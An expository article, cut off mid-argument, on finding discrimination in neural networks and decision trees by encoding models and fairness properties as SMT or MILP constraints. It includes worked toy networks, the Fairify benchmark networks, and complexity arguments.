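# Constraint solving and heuristic search for finding discrimination in neural networks and other decision models

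## What it means to check a decision model for discrimination

A decision model is a program that takes a description of a person and makes a decision, such as whether to grant a loan or invite an applicant to interview. Most such programs now learn their rule from past records, so there is no written rule to read to see whether race or sex affects the decision. Researchers therefore check a finished model by looking for two people who differ only in race, sex, age or a similar attribute and who get different decisions. One family of methods translates the model and the question into logical and arithmetic constraints, and a solver then finds such a pair or proves that none exists. Another family tries many inputs, guided by chance or by the model's gradients. This takes little computation, but failing to find a pair doesn't prove that none exists.

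*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) gives one such pair for AC3, a small neural network that uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Both people are 89 years old, work 59 hours a week, and have the same schooling, occupation, marital status and other attributes. According to the paper, they differ only in race, and the network puts them in different classes. The paper's tool, also called Fairify, found the pair in about 21 seconds.

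The printed example appears to contain two small write-up errors. The two lists of attribute values differ in their ninth entry. In the census data's column order on OpenML, a public repository of data sets, the eighth column is race and the ninth is sex, once the survey weight that the lists omit is dropped. The text also describes the two outcomes as good and bad credit, which belong to a different data set. The pair has the right form whichever attribute differs.

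### Individual fairness and group fairness

Call race, sex, age and the like *protected attributes*: inputs that should not by themselves change the decision. Split each input into its protected part $p$ and the rest, $n$, and let $D$ be the set of valid inputs. A model $M$ has a *discriminatory pair* if there are two inputs $x=(p,n)$ and $x'=(p',n)$ such that

$$x, x' \in D,\qquad p\neq p',\qquad M(x)\neq M(x').$$

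A model satisfies *individual fairness* if $D$ contains no such pair. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) uses this definition and adds that when there are several protected attributes, at least one must differ. Papers also call the pair, or one member of it, a witness, a counterexample or a discriminatory instance.

An input is valid if every attribute falls within the range that $D$ fixes for it. Biswas and Rajan take these ranges from the training data, so weekly working hours in the census networks run from 1 to 100. A combination of values doesn't have to appear in the data to be valid, so an 89-year-old who works 59 hours a week counts even if the census never recorded one.

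Some experiments use variants of the basic definition. Biswas and Rajan also check a stricter property, in which the two people may differ slightly in an unprotected attribute as well, such as by a few years of age. A model that passes the stricter check also passes the basic one, but not the other way round. They also run targeted checks of one part of the population, such as people with a bachelor's degree or a doctorate. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's scores instead of its decisions, and counts a pair as a violation when the scores differ by more than 0.05. This is neither stricter nor looser than the basic definition. If the cut-off for a yes is 0.5, scores of 0.90 and 0.80 are a violation even though both people get a yes, while 0.51 and 0.49 pass even though the decisions differ.

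Group fairness compares rates. A common form, demographic parity, requires the model to approve the same share of each group. Biswas and Rajan describe this as an average-case property and individual fairness as a worst-case one, and they prefer the latter because averages can cancel. Suppose a lender's model approves women but not men among applicants with short credit histories, and men but not women among those with long ones. If both kinds of history are equally common in both groups, the approval rates come out identical, yet every single applicant would have got the opposite answer by changing sex. The failure runs the other way too. A model that never reads race has no discriminatory pair with respect to race, and it may still refuse one racial group far more often because income or postcode tracks race. (Whether individual fairness captures what people mean by discrimination is thus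 a fair question, and a separate one from how to check it.)

Checking the two properties also requires different inputs. A rate depends on the population over which it is measured, so *FairSquare*, the group-fairness verifier that *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) describes, takes a population model alongside the decision program, and its answer holds for that population. Checking individual fairness requires the ranges that define $D$, but no probabilities.

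### One person or everybody

Checking a model for one given person is trivial. The census data record five values for race, so running the model five times, once with each value, shows whether it treats that person the same regardless of race. Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, call this the local version of individual fairness. The global version requires the same for every person in the domain. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) makes much the same distinction, with local fairness covering regions around given inputs and global fairness covering the entire input space.

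GC3, a credit-risk network with only nine hidden neurons, has an input domain of more than 435 trillion individuals by Kim and colleagues' count. Checking them all at a million per second would take nearly fourteen years. If an attribute can take any real value, the domain is infinite.

Plenty of tools already verify neural networks, but most of them verify *robustness*, which is a local property. It says that for one fixed input $x_0$, no input within a small distance $\delta$ gets a different label:

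$$\|x_0-x'\|\le\delta \;\Rightarrow\; M(x_0)=M(x').$$

Making $\delta$ so large that the neighbourhood covers the whole domain does not turn such a tool into a fairness checker. As Kim and colleagues explain, the tool would then try to prove that the model gives everyone the same answer, and a model that does so is useless. Fairness allows the decision to vary between applicants, provided it doesn't vary between two who differ only in protected attributes such as race or sex. A fairness check therefore has to cover all pairs of inputs in the domain that share the same unprotected attributes but may differ in the protected ones.

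### The models and the solvers

Most networks in this literature are *feed-forward ReLU networks*, in which numbers pass through layers of neurons without looping back. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up (usually with a constant), and applies $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. If the sum is positive, the neuron outputs it and is called *active*; otherwise it outputs 0 and is called *inactive*.

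Kim and colleagues give a toy network for hiring that is small enough to work through by hand. It reads an interview score $s$ from 1 to 5, a gender $g$ (0 for a woman, 1 for a man) and years of experience $e$ from 0 to 5:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(2s+0.5g+1.2e),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-0.2s+0.7g+0.4e),\quad o=0.2h_1-h_2.$$

The applicant gets a yes if $o>0$. A woman with an interview score of 1 and three years of experience has $h_1=5.6$, $h_2=1.0$ and $o=0.12$, so she gets a yes. A man with the same record has $h_1=6.1$, $h_2=1.7$ and $o=-0.48$, so he gets a no, and the two form a discriminatory pair. The domain holds only 60 people, or 30 pairs, and running the formula on all of them finds six discriminatory pairs. All six have an interview score of 1 or 2 and favour the woman.

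An input's *activation pattern* is the list of neurons that are active for it. Once the pattern is fixed, each $\max$ disappears and the network becomes a single linear formula. Two neurons allow at most four patterns, and each additional neuron doubles that maximum.

A *decision tree* is simpler. It tests one attribute at a time, and the results determine which branch to follow to a decision. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) uses a small tree for loans. If the applicant's contract is shorter than 10, an income below $30,000 leads to no loan and a higher income to a high one. If the contract is 10 or longer, an income below $50,000 leads to a medium loan and a higher income to a high one. Each branch is already a logical statement of the form "if these conditions hold, the class is this", so trees are easy to encode for a solver.

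The solver is usually an *SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver*, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. Sharma and Wehrheim used Z3, a widely used SMT solver, to test their tree for monotonicity, which here means that a longer contract should never lead to a smaller loan. They had Z3 search for two applicants with equal income of whom the one with the longer contract gets the smaller loan. Z3 found such a pair with an income of 30, where a contract of 9 gets a high loan and a contract of 10 gets a medium one.

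Fairness queries also encode the violation they are meant to find. *SAT* means that all the constraints can hold at once, and the solver returns a discriminatory pair. *UNSAT* means that no such pair exists within the stated ranges, and the result is a *certificate*. *Unknown* means that the solver ran out of time before reaching either result.

*Mixed-integer linear programming*, or MILP, treats the same problem as optimisation. A MILP solver finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers. A variable that can only be 0 or 1 can record whether a ReLU neuron is active, which is enough to describe a network exactly. Akash and colleagues use the solver to maximise the difference in output between two people who agree in their unprotected attributes. If the maximum is at most 0.05, the network passes. The result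 therefore gives the size of the largest difference, whereas a bare SMT query returns only a yes or no with an example. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes fairness auditing in general as the optimisation problem of finding the pair or subgroup that violates the criterion most strongly.

A verification method is *sound* if every region it certifies as free of discriminatory pairs really contains none. It is *complete* if, given unlimited time, it settles every case. Soundness is the greater concern, because anyone can confirm a discriminatory pair by running the model twice, but there is no comparably quick way to check a claim that no such pair exists among trillions of possible people.

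An SMT or MILP solver working on an exact description of a network is in principle both sound and complete, though with a time limit it will often return "unknown". Kim and colleagues deliberately gave up completeness in their tool, FairQuant. It computes ranges that are guaranteed to contain the network's outputs but may be wider than necessary, and it leaves a region undecided when the ranges are too wide. Its certificates remain sound. Huang and colleagues state that the guarantees of their own solver-based tool, PyFair, hold only if the description of the model and its domain is exact and the tool has explored every feasible path. They report a run that stops early as inconclusive.

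### Testing, verification and a mixture of the two

*Testing* needs little more than the ability to run the model. The tester supplies the model, the protected attributes and the valid ranges, and gets back any discriminatory pairs the search finds. In the toy hiring network, a pair drawn at random is discriminatory one time in five, so a few dozen draws will almost surely expose the problem. In a large domain, discriminatory pairs may be so rare that no draw hits one, and a tester who finds none can't tell whether the model is fair. Some testing tools use gradients and so need to see inside the network, and some use constraint solvers to produce their test inputs. Using a solver doesn't make a testing tool a verifier because, as Biswas and Rajan point out, such tools still cannot guarantee the absence of violations.

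*Verification* needs the model's weights or branches, a formal statement of the fairness property and a time budget. It returns a pair of inputs that violates the property, a certificate that no such pair exists, or "unknown". *Correct-By-Construction* notes that none of these results repairs the model.

Sharma and Wehrheim propose *verification-based testing* for black-box models, which an auditor can query but not open. They train a decision tree to approximate the model's outputs on random inputs, then use a solver to search the tree for violations. Because the tree may differ from the model, they test each candidate violation on the model itself. If none is confirmed, they add the model's outputs on those candidates to the training data and train a better tree. An UNSAT result is much weaker here than when the solver checks the model directly, because it proves only that the tree has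 no violations. The model may still have violations where the tree approximates it badly.

### The data and the 25 networks

Much of the evidence on solvers comes from 25 neural networks that Biswas and Rajan collected for Fairify. They took 16 from Kaggle, a site where people publish data sets and models, and the rest from earlier research on fairness testing and verification. They put the networks and data online, and Kim and colleagues later used all 25, while Akash and colleagues used 20.

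| Data set | Records | Attributes | What the model predicts | Networks | Neurons, Fairify's count | Hidden neurons, FairQuant's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 32,561 | 13 | income above $50,000 | AC1–12 | 10–221 | 10–200 |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 20 | credit risk | GC1–5 | 23–138 | 9–124 |
| Bank Marketing | 45,000 | 16 | whether a client takes a term deposit | BM1–8 | 35–318 | 18–300 |
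| COMPAS | 6,172 | 6 | risk of reoffending | seven added for FairQuant | – | 24–10,000 |

The Adult data come from the 1994 US census, according to Hugging Face's *Adult Census Income Dataset*. The Bank Marketing data come from a Portuguese bank. Kim and colleagues trained the COMPAS networks themselves because they found the original 25 too small to show how a method scales.

The table gives two neuron counts for the same 25 networks, one from Fairify and one from FairQuant. FairQuant's figures cover only hidden neurons and are lower than Fairify's for 20 of the networks. AC3, for instance, has 71 neurons by Fairify's count and 50 by FairQuant's. The counts are the same for the other five, AC8 to AC12. The networks are small by either count, and their inputs are short rows of personal data. Biswas and Rajan say that models for images or text would need a different approach.

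Papers that check the same network can also choose different protected attributes. In their main results, Biswas and Rajan use race for the Adult networks and sex for the German Credit ones, while Kim and colleagues use gender and age. Both papers use age for Bank Marketing. Biswas and Rajan report that their verdicts were consistent across protected attributes, but counting discriminatory pairs in AC3 with respect to race is still a different query from counting them with respect to gender.

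## Turning the model and the fairness question into constraints

A solver needs the model and the fairness question as one set of constraints whose solutions are exactly the discriminatory pairs. A network small enough to check by hand shows how to build such a set. It reads a protected attribute $p$, which is 0 or 1, and an unprotected attribute $n$, a whole number from 0 to 10:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(n+2p-5),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(n-8),\qquad y=h_1-h_2-1.$$

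The model accepts an applicant if $y>0$. These are its scores:

| $n$ | 0–3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y$ if $p=0$ | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| $y$ if $p=1$ | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

At $n=5$ the model rejects an applicant with $p=0$ and accepts one with $p=1$. The same happens at $n=6$, where a score of exactly 0 means rejection. At every other value of $n$ both applicants get the same decision, so a correct encoding must yield exactly the pairs at $n=5$ and $n=6$.

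### Two copies and a negated property

Fairness compares two runs of the model, so the constraints have to describe the model twice. One copy uses the variables $p,n,h_1,h_2,y$ and the other uses the same letters with a prime. The full query for the small network is

$$\begin{aligned}
&p,p'\in\{0,1\},\qquad n,n'\in\{0,1,\dots,10\},\\
&h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(n+2p-5),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(n-8),\quad y=h_1-h_2-1,\\
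&h_1'=\mathrm{ReLU}(n'+2p'-5),\quad h_2'=\mathrm{ReLU}(n'-8),\quad y'=h_1'-h_2'-1,\\
&n=n',\qquad p\neq p',\\
&(y>0\wedge y'\le 0)\ \vee\ (y\le 0\wedge y'>0).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line gives the valid ranges, and the next two give the computation in each copy. The last two lines require that the two people differ only in the protected attribute and get different decisions. Biswas and Rajan build Fairify's query from the same parts.

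The final line negates the fairness requirement. Fairness must hold for every pair, but a solver searches for one assignment of values, so the query has to describe a violation.

This query is easy to solve by hand. Both copies share $n$, so $h_2=h_2'$, and the scores can differ only through $h_1$, which is never smaller for $p=1$ than for $p=0$. The rejected applicant must therefore have $p=0$. If $n\ge 8$, the model accepts that applicant with a score of 2, so $n$ is at most 7 and $h_2$ is 0. The model then rejects the applicant with $p=0$ when $\mathrm{ReLU}(n-5)\le 1$, or $n\le 6$, and accepts the one with $p=1$ when $\mathrm{ReLU}(n-3)>1$, or $n>4$. Both conditions hold only when $n$ is 5 or 6.

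The constraint $p\neq p'$ is redundant here because a deterministic model can't give two decisions for the same input, but it matters in the relaxed query described below. With several protected attributes, Huang and colleagues write it as an "or" that requires at least one attribute to differ, since requiring all of them to differ would miss pairs of people who differ only in race.

Users don't have to write such formulas themselves. Sharma, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *MLCheck*, describe a testing tool of the same name that accepts properties as short Python programs. Calls to `Assume` state conditions on the inputs, and calls to `Assert` state what must then be true of the outputs. For the small network, with $p$ as attribute 0 and $n$ as attribute 1, fairness comes out as:

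```
Assume('x[0] != y[0]')
Assume('x[1] == y[1]')
Assert('model.predict(x) == model.predict(y)')
```

The tool translates this into "assume and not assert", and it generates one copy of the model formula for each input that appears inside `predict`. For attributes $a,b,c,d$ with $b$ protected, the property part is

$$(a_1=a_2)\wedge\neg(b_1=b_2)\wedge(c_1=c_2)\wedge(d_1=d_2)\wedge\neg(\mathit{class}_1=\mathit{class}_2).$$

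MLCheck combines this formula with a simpler model that stands in for the one under test. Writing the short program takes as much care as writing the formula would. The paper's general version of the program loops over the attributes with a Python range that stops one short, so as printed it leaves the last attribute unconstrained. The formula for four attributes covers all of them.

### Decision trees

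In a decision tree, each path from the root to a leaf becomes one implication. *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model and Detection of its Violating-input-value Ranges* (2019) gives the general form. For a path with conditions $c_1,\dots,c_k$ that ends in a leaf with value $v$, it is

$$(c_1\wedge c_2\wedge\dots\wedge c_k)\rightarrow(\mathit{class}=v).$$

Any input satisfies all the conditions of exactly one path, and that path's implication determines the class. Every other implication has a false left-hand side, so it holds whatever the class is.

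The loan tree that Sharma and Wehrheim tested for monotonicity has four paths. Their Z3 script numbers the classes (no loan is 0, medium is 1, high is 2) and writes the paths as

$$\begin{aligned}
(\mathit{contract}<10\wedge \mathit{income}<30)&\rightarrow \mathit{class}=0,\\
(\mathit{contract}<10\wedge \mathit{income}\ge 30)&\rightarrow \mathit{class}=2,\\
(\mathit{contract}\ge 10\wedge \mathit{income}<50)&\rightarrow \mathit{class}=1,\\
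(\mathit{contract}\ge 10\wedge \mathit{income}\ge 50)&\rightarrow \mathit{class}=2.
\end{aligned}$$

The script contains these lines twice, once for each applicant. Monotonicity appears only in two further assertions, so replacing them would turn the script into a fairness query. The data also include each applicant's number of children, but the tree never tests it and the script has no variable for it.

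The "if" in each implication is essential. Sharma and colleagues use a different encoding, in which each node has a Boolean variable that is true when the input reaches that node. As printed, their constraint for a leaf sets the leaf's class but omits the condition that the input reaches the leaf. Read literally, the constraints for two leaves with different classes would contradict each other, so every query would return UNSAT, the same result that would normally certify that no violation exists. MLCheck does find violations on trees, so the error is presumably only in the write-up.

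Many deployed models add up the outputs of many trees. To encode such a model, each tree gets its own output variable, and one more constraint sums these variables. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) gives an example of a loan model with three trees that read income, race and age. For an applicant with income 500, race code 1 and age 40, the trees output 0.85, 0.70 and 0.72. The total of 2.27 corresponds to a probability of about 0.91, so the model approves the loan. The trees have three, four and two paths, so there are 24 combinations of one path from each. Real ensembles are much larger. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026), which concerns ground movement in earthquakes, encodes 100 trees of depth 5 as nested if-then-else terms with 2,380 leaves in total. A fairness query on that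 model would need two copies of every leaf.

### A ReLU neuron in SMT

Call a neuron's weighted sum $a$ and its output $h$. Sharma and colleagues encode the neuron with an equation for the sum and a choice between two cases:

$$a=\sum_j w_jx_j+b,\qquad (a<0\wedge h=0)\ \vee\ (a\ge 0\wedge h=a).$$

Both cases are linear, and an SMT solver can handle the "or" between them directly. Choosing a case for every neuron gives an activation pattern. Suppose that in the small network the solver sets $p=0$ and $p'=1$, and takes $h_1$ and $h_1'$ as active and $h_2$ and $h_2'$ as inactive. The scores become $y=n-6$ and $y'=n-4$, and the pattern requires $5\le n\le 7$. Adding the constraint $y\le 0<y'$ leaves $n=5$ and $n=6$, so this pattern contains both discriminatory pairs. To prove a network fair, the solver has to show that no pattern contains a discriminatory pair.

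### The same neuron in MILP

A MILP solver works with linear constraints that must all hold together, so the choice between the two cases has to go into a variable. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, split the weighted sum into a positive part $h$, which is the neuron's output, and a slack variable $s$ that absorbs the negative part:

$$a=h-s,\qquad h\ge 0,\quad s\ge 0.$$

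These constraints are not enough. If $a=2$, then $h=2$ and $s=0$ is the right answer, but $h=7$ and $s=5$ also fits, and a solver looking for a large output would take advantage of that. Fischetti and Jo therefore add a variable $z\in\{0,1\}$ that forces one of the two parts to be zero:

$$z=1\rightarrow h\le 0,\qquad z=0\rightarrow s\le 0.$$

So $z=1$ means that the neuron is inactive. Given bounds $-M^-\le a\le M^+$, with both constants at least 0, the implications become ordinary linear inequalities:

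$$h\le M^+(1-z),\qquad s\le M^-z.$$

In the small network, $n+2p-5$ runs from −5 to 7, so the first neuron gets $h_1\le 7(1-z_1)$ and $s_1\le 5z_1$. These bounds have to be correct, because if someone wrote 1 in place of 7 in both copies, $h_1$ could never exceed 1, no applicant could reach a positive score, and the solver would certify an unfair network.

Bounds that are correct but too wide slow the solver down without changing the answer. Fischetti and Jo tighten them by computing the largest possible $h$ and $s$ for each neuron from the earlier layers alone. They tested this on networks that recognise handwritten digits, using the solver to find the smallest change to an image that produces a chosen wrong label. For a network with 70 hidden neurons, the tighter bounds raised the share of runs finished within five minutes from 7% to 67%.

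*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) has a version that looks different, with a 0/1 variable $t$ that is 1 when the neuron is active and with bounds $l\le a\le u$:

$$h\ge a,\quad h\ge 0,\quad h\le a-l(1-t),\quad h\le u\,t.$$

It is the same encoding. Substituting $s=h-a$, $z=1-t$, $M^-=-l$ and $M^+=u$ turns one into the other.

Akash and colleagues' tool HyFair uses Fischetti and Jo's form for both copies and maximises the absolute difference between their outputs. In *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (2020), John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha point out that the two people are interchangeable, so a solver can maximise the plain difference instead of its absolute value.

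In the small network the largest difference is 2, and the solver could return any $n$ from 5 to 10, but the decision changes only at 5 and 6. To find a changed decision, one can require $y\le 0$ and maximise $y'$. The maximum of $y'$ is 2, at $n=6$. Since this is above 0, the model rejects one of these two people and accepts the other.

HyFair's published formulation has a related gap for networks with one output neuron per class, but not for those with a single output neuron. It takes the largest final-layer score as the output of each copy and compares the two. If one person gets scores of 2 and 1 and the other gets 1 and 2, the largest score is 2 both times, so the difference is 0 even though the predicted classes are opposite.

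### Replacing sigmoid and softmax with raw scores

Most classifiers turn their raw scores into probabilities at the end. With one output neuron they usually apply the sigmoid function, $\mathrm{Sig}(y)=1/(1+e^{-y})$, and say yes if the result is above 0.5. Exponentials don't fit into linear arithmetic, but the decision doesn't need them, because the sigmoid always increases and equals 0.5 at $y=0$:

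$$\mathrm{Sig}(y)>0.5\iff y>0.$$

Softmax, the usual choice with several output neurons, divides each $e^{y_i}$ by the sum of them all. The class with the highest probability is therefore the one with the highest raw score, so for two classes, comparing $y_0$ with $y_1$ is enough. Biswas and Rajan, and Huang and colleagues, both encode the decision this way and leave out the exponentials.

Constraints can mishandle ties. Biswas and Rajan count a pair as a violation only if one score is below 0 and the other is above it. A score of exactly 0 is neither, so on the small network their condition finds the pair at $n=5$ and misses the one at $n=6$. Exact zeros should be rare in a network with trained decimal weights, but a certificate from that query doesn't strictly cover them. Sharma and colleagues let the solver pick any class whose score is at least as high as every other, so in a tie it may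 report a pair that the model in fact treats alike. This is a smaller problem, because running the model on the pair reveals the mistake.

The shortcut works for decisions but not for differences in probability. A probability gap of 0.05 corresponds to a raw-score gap of about 0.2 around a probability of 0.5, but about 1.8 between 0.94 and 0.99. Akash and colleagues define their tolerance of 0.05 on probabilities, but their printed constraints only go as far as the raw scores, where a gap of 0.05 is a different tolerance.

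### Two copies as one network

Huang and colleagues build the two copies into a single larger network, so that a tool for exploring one network can also check fairness. Their tool, PyFair, then searches the paths through it. The larger network reads $(p,n,p')$, with the unprotected attributes entered only once. Split the original first layer's weights into $A$, the columns for protected attributes, and $B$, the columns for the rest, and call its constants $b$. The combined first layer then has the weights and constants

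$$\begin{bmatrix}A&B&0\\0&B&A\end{bmatrix},\qquad \begin{bmatrix}b\\b\end{bmatrix}.$$

A later layer with weights $C$ and constants $c$ keeps the copies apart:

$$\begin{bmatrix}C&0\\0&C\end{bmatrix},\qquad \begin{bmatrix}c\\c\end{bmatrix}.$$

A final comparison outputs 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they agree. For the small network, the combined first layer has

$$\begin{bmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&0\\0&1&2\\0&1&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad \begin{bmatrix}-5\\-8\\-5\\-8\end{bmatrix}.$$

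For the input $(0,5,1)$, the weighted sums are 0, −3, 2 and −3, and the neurons output 0, 0, 2 and 0. The scores are $y=-1$ and $y'=1$, so the decisions differ and the combined network outputs 1. The second and fourth rows of the matrix are identical because $h_2$ doesn't depend on $p$, so an encoder could compute that neuron once and use it in both copies.

The equivalence theorem says that nothing gets lost in this construction. Let $C_M$ be the original classifier's decision, $\widetilde M$ the combined network, and

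$$D_2=\{(p,n,p') : (p,n)\in D,\ (p',n)\in D,\ p\neq p'\}.$$

If $C_M$ is deterministic, then it has a discriminatory pair if and only if some $(p,n,p')\in D_2$ has $\widetilde M(p,n,p')=1$. This follows from the definitions, since a discriminatory pair $(p,n),(p',n)$ gives a point of $D_2$ at which the decisions differ, and any such point gives back a discriminatory pair. The theorem turns the problem into a search over one network but doesn't shorten the search.

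It also assumes exact arithmetic, but software runs a network with rounded floating-point numbers. Huang and colleagues caution that their results do not automatically carry over to every detail of such an implementation.

### Which inputs count as people

Without constraints on the domain, a solver can return people who can't exist. The simplest constraint limits each attribute to a range. Whole-number attributes also need to stay whole, but enforcing this makes solving slower, so John and colleagues let some of them take fractional values. A certificate for this larger domain also holds for the real one, but a pair that the solver finds may be spurious because it may contain fractional values that no real person could have.

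For example, if the weight on $p$ in the worked network changes from 2 to 0.4 and the final −1 changes to −1.5, the model accepts $p=0$ when $n>6.5$ and $p=1$ when $n>6.1$. No whole number lies between 6.1 and 6.5, so the network is fair, but a solver that allows fractions can still return $n=6.3$. John and colleagues reject such pairs and keep searching, possibly forever. For attributes with only a few values, such as yes-or-no answers, their method avoids fractions by solving a separate problem for each combination of values.

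Categories often enter a network in *one-hot* form, with one 0/1 input per category. Five values of race become inputs $r_1,\dots,r_5$ with the constraint

$$r_1+r_2+r_3+r_4+r_5=1,\qquad r_i\in\{0,1\}.$$

If an encoder leaves out the sum, the solver can return a person with two races or none. Networks also tend to take rescaled inputs. If ages from 18 to 98 are rescaled to values between 0 and 1, the encoder can keep a whole-number variable for age and define the network's input as $x=(\mathit{age}-18)/80$. Huang and colleagues stress that the domain constraints must be rescaled in the same way as the features.

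Ranges for single attributes still allow contradictory combinations. The census data record schooling twice, as a category and as a number, and the region in which Fairify found its example pair lets the two vary independently. Akash and colleagues add rules of thumb, for instance that a married woman can't have the relationship status "husband". But if sex is the protected attribute, this rule leaves a husband with no female counterpart who has the same unprotected attributes. The query then never compares him with anyone, so a model could favour husbands over wives and still pass.

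### Selected groups and similar people

*Targeted fairness* restricts the query to part of the population by replacing the domain's ranges with narrower ones, $l_i\le x_i\le u_i$. Biswas and Rajan's example is people in sales with at least a high-school education who work more than 50 hours a week. In the small network, a query restricted to $n\ge 7$ is UNSAT, which certifies that the model is fair for those applicants but doesn't settle whether it is fair for the others.

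*ε-fairness*, the stricter property that lets unprotected attributes differ slightly, replaces the constraint $x_j=x_j'$ with

$$-\varepsilon_j\le x_j-x_j'\le\varepsilon_j,$$

which is still linear. John and colleagues set such thresholds for groups of attributes. A threshold of 0 for every unprotected attribute and no limit on the protected ones gives back the basic definition. For attributes stored as category codes a small threshold makes little sense, since codes 2 and 3 are neighbours only by an accident of numbering. In one of their queries, Biswas and Rajan instead count two people as similar regardless of marital status.

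With $\varepsilon=1$ on $n$, the small network has six violating pairs instead of two. In one of them, it rejects an applicant with $p=0$ and $n=4$ and accepts one with $p=1$ and $n=5$. But more violations don't always mean more discrimination. Without the term $2p$, the network never reads the protected attribute and accepts everyone with $n\ge 7$. It still fails the relaxed query, because it rejects an applicant with $p=0$ and $n=6$ and accepts one with $p=1$ and $n=7$, even though only the difference in $n$ affects its decisions.

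Zhao and colleagues point out that if a decision depends on a continuous attribute, ε-fairness always has counterexamples, because someone is always just below the cut-off and someone else just above it. They use a variant from Athavale and colleagues that adds a confidence threshold $\kappa$, so that a pair counts only if the model's confidence in at least one of the two decisions exceeds $\kappa$. If the probability of a yes is the sigmoid of the score and $\kappa=0.75$, the network that ignores $p$ now passes, because its confidence is 0.5 at $n=6$ and 0.73 at $n=7$. The original network still fails, because three of its six pairs remain. One of the three excluded pairs is at $n=5$, where the applicants differ only in $p$ and the model is only 73% confident in each decision.

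## Why the cost of solving grows so fast

A fairness query is roughly twice as long as a description of the model, so it can be written down quickly even for a large network. Answering it can take far longer. A single decision tree needs a modest number of comparisons, and a linear model usually needs just one. For tree ensembles and neural networks, every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case, so adding a few trees or neurons can multiply the running time.

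### Linear classifiers and single trees

A linear classifier multiplies each attribute by a weight, adds up the results and accepts the applicant if the total is above 0. Write the total as $q(n)+v\cdot p$, where $q(n)$ collects the constant and the unprotected terms. If the protected part $v\cdot p$ can be anything from $v_{\min}$ to $v_{\max}$, a discriminatory pair exists exactly when some valid $n$ satisfies

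$$-v_{\max}<q(n)\le -v_{\min}.$$

For the score $n+3p-7$, with $p$ equal to 0 or 1, the condition is $-3<n-7\le 0$. The model's decision therefore depends on $p$ for applicants with $n$ equal to 5, 6 or 7.

If the unprotected attributes vary continuously, $q(n)$ takes every value between its minimum and its maximum, so we can tell whether the model is fair by comparing two intervals. Few such models are fair, because unless the classifier gives everyone the same decision, it is fair only if the protected terms can't change the score at all.

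Whole-number attributes leave gaps between the possible values of $q(n)$, and a narrow window can fall into a gap. Deciding whether any value lands in the window is hard in theory. For example, if the attributes $x_i$ are yes-or-no, the weights $a_i$ are whole numbers, and the score is $\sum_i a_ix_i-t+p$, then changing $p$ changes the decision exactly when the weights of the attributes that equal 1 add up to $t$. This is the subset-sum problem, which is *NP-complete*. A proposed solution is quick to check, but every known method of finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. In practice the problem is hard only when there are many attributes and the weights have many digits, because otherwise a program can list all the sums that occur. The same gaps give rise to the spurious fractional people that John and colleagues' method has to reject.

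John and colleagues wrote verifiers for linear classifiers and for kernelised ones, such as support vector machines, which score an input by its similarity to stored examples. With a non-linear measure of similarity, the effect of $p$ depends on $n$, so no single window covers the whole domain. Biswas and Rajan note that this work doesn't extend to neural networks.

In a decision tree, a discriminatory pair can exist only if two leaves with different classes have conditions on the unprotected attributes that the same person can meet. A tree with $L$ leaves has at most $L^2$ pairs of leaves, and checking each pair takes one comparison of ranges per attribute. A thousand leaves give at most a million pairs, which a computer can check in moments.

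Suppose that contract length were a protected attribute in Sharma and Wehrheim's loan tree. Its four leaves form six pairs. Three are impossible because the two applicants would need different incomes, and one has a high loan at both leaves. The other two are violations. Applicants with an income below 30 get no loan on a short contract and a medium loan on a long one. Applicants with an income from 30 up to 50 get a high loan on a short contract and a medium loan on a long one.

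### Why ensembles and networks are hard

The same method becomes impractical for a sum of many trees, because it has to consider every combination of one leaf from each tree. Zhao and colleagues' example with three trees has 24 combinations, and so 576 ordered pairs. The earthquake model with 100 trees and 2,380 leaves has roughly $10^{138}$ combinations before any pairing. Most are impossible, for instance because they require a value to be both below 3 and above 5, but a solver still has to rule them out.

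To show that no clever shortcut is likely to work for every model, one translates a problem already known to be hard into a question about the model. The usual choice is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses joined by "and", and each clause consists of three literals (variables or their negations) joined by "or":

$$(a\vee b\vee c)\wedge(\neg a\vee b\vee\neg c).$$

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause in a formula true. It is NP-complete. A fast exact method for networks that also handled translated 3-SAT formulas would be a fast method for 3-SAT.

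Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, give such a translation for ReLU networks. True becomes 1, false becomes 0, and $\neg a$ becomes $1-a$. A single neuron is then enough to evaluate a clause with literals $q_1,q_2,q_3$:

$$y=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-q_1-q_2-q_3).$$

If at least one literal is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and $y=1$. If all three are 0, it outputs 1 and $y=0$. The network adds up the $y$ values of all $m$ clauses, and the total reaches $m$ only if every clause is true. The network can therefore output $m$ exactly when the formula has a solution.

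This shows that it is hard to decide whether a network can reach a given output, and a small change turns the construction into a fairness query. Let the variables be unprotected yes-or-no attributes, add a protected attribute $p$ that is 0 or 1, and accept an applicant if

$$p-\tfrac12-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{ReLU}(1-q_{i1}-q_{i2}-q_{i3})>0.$$

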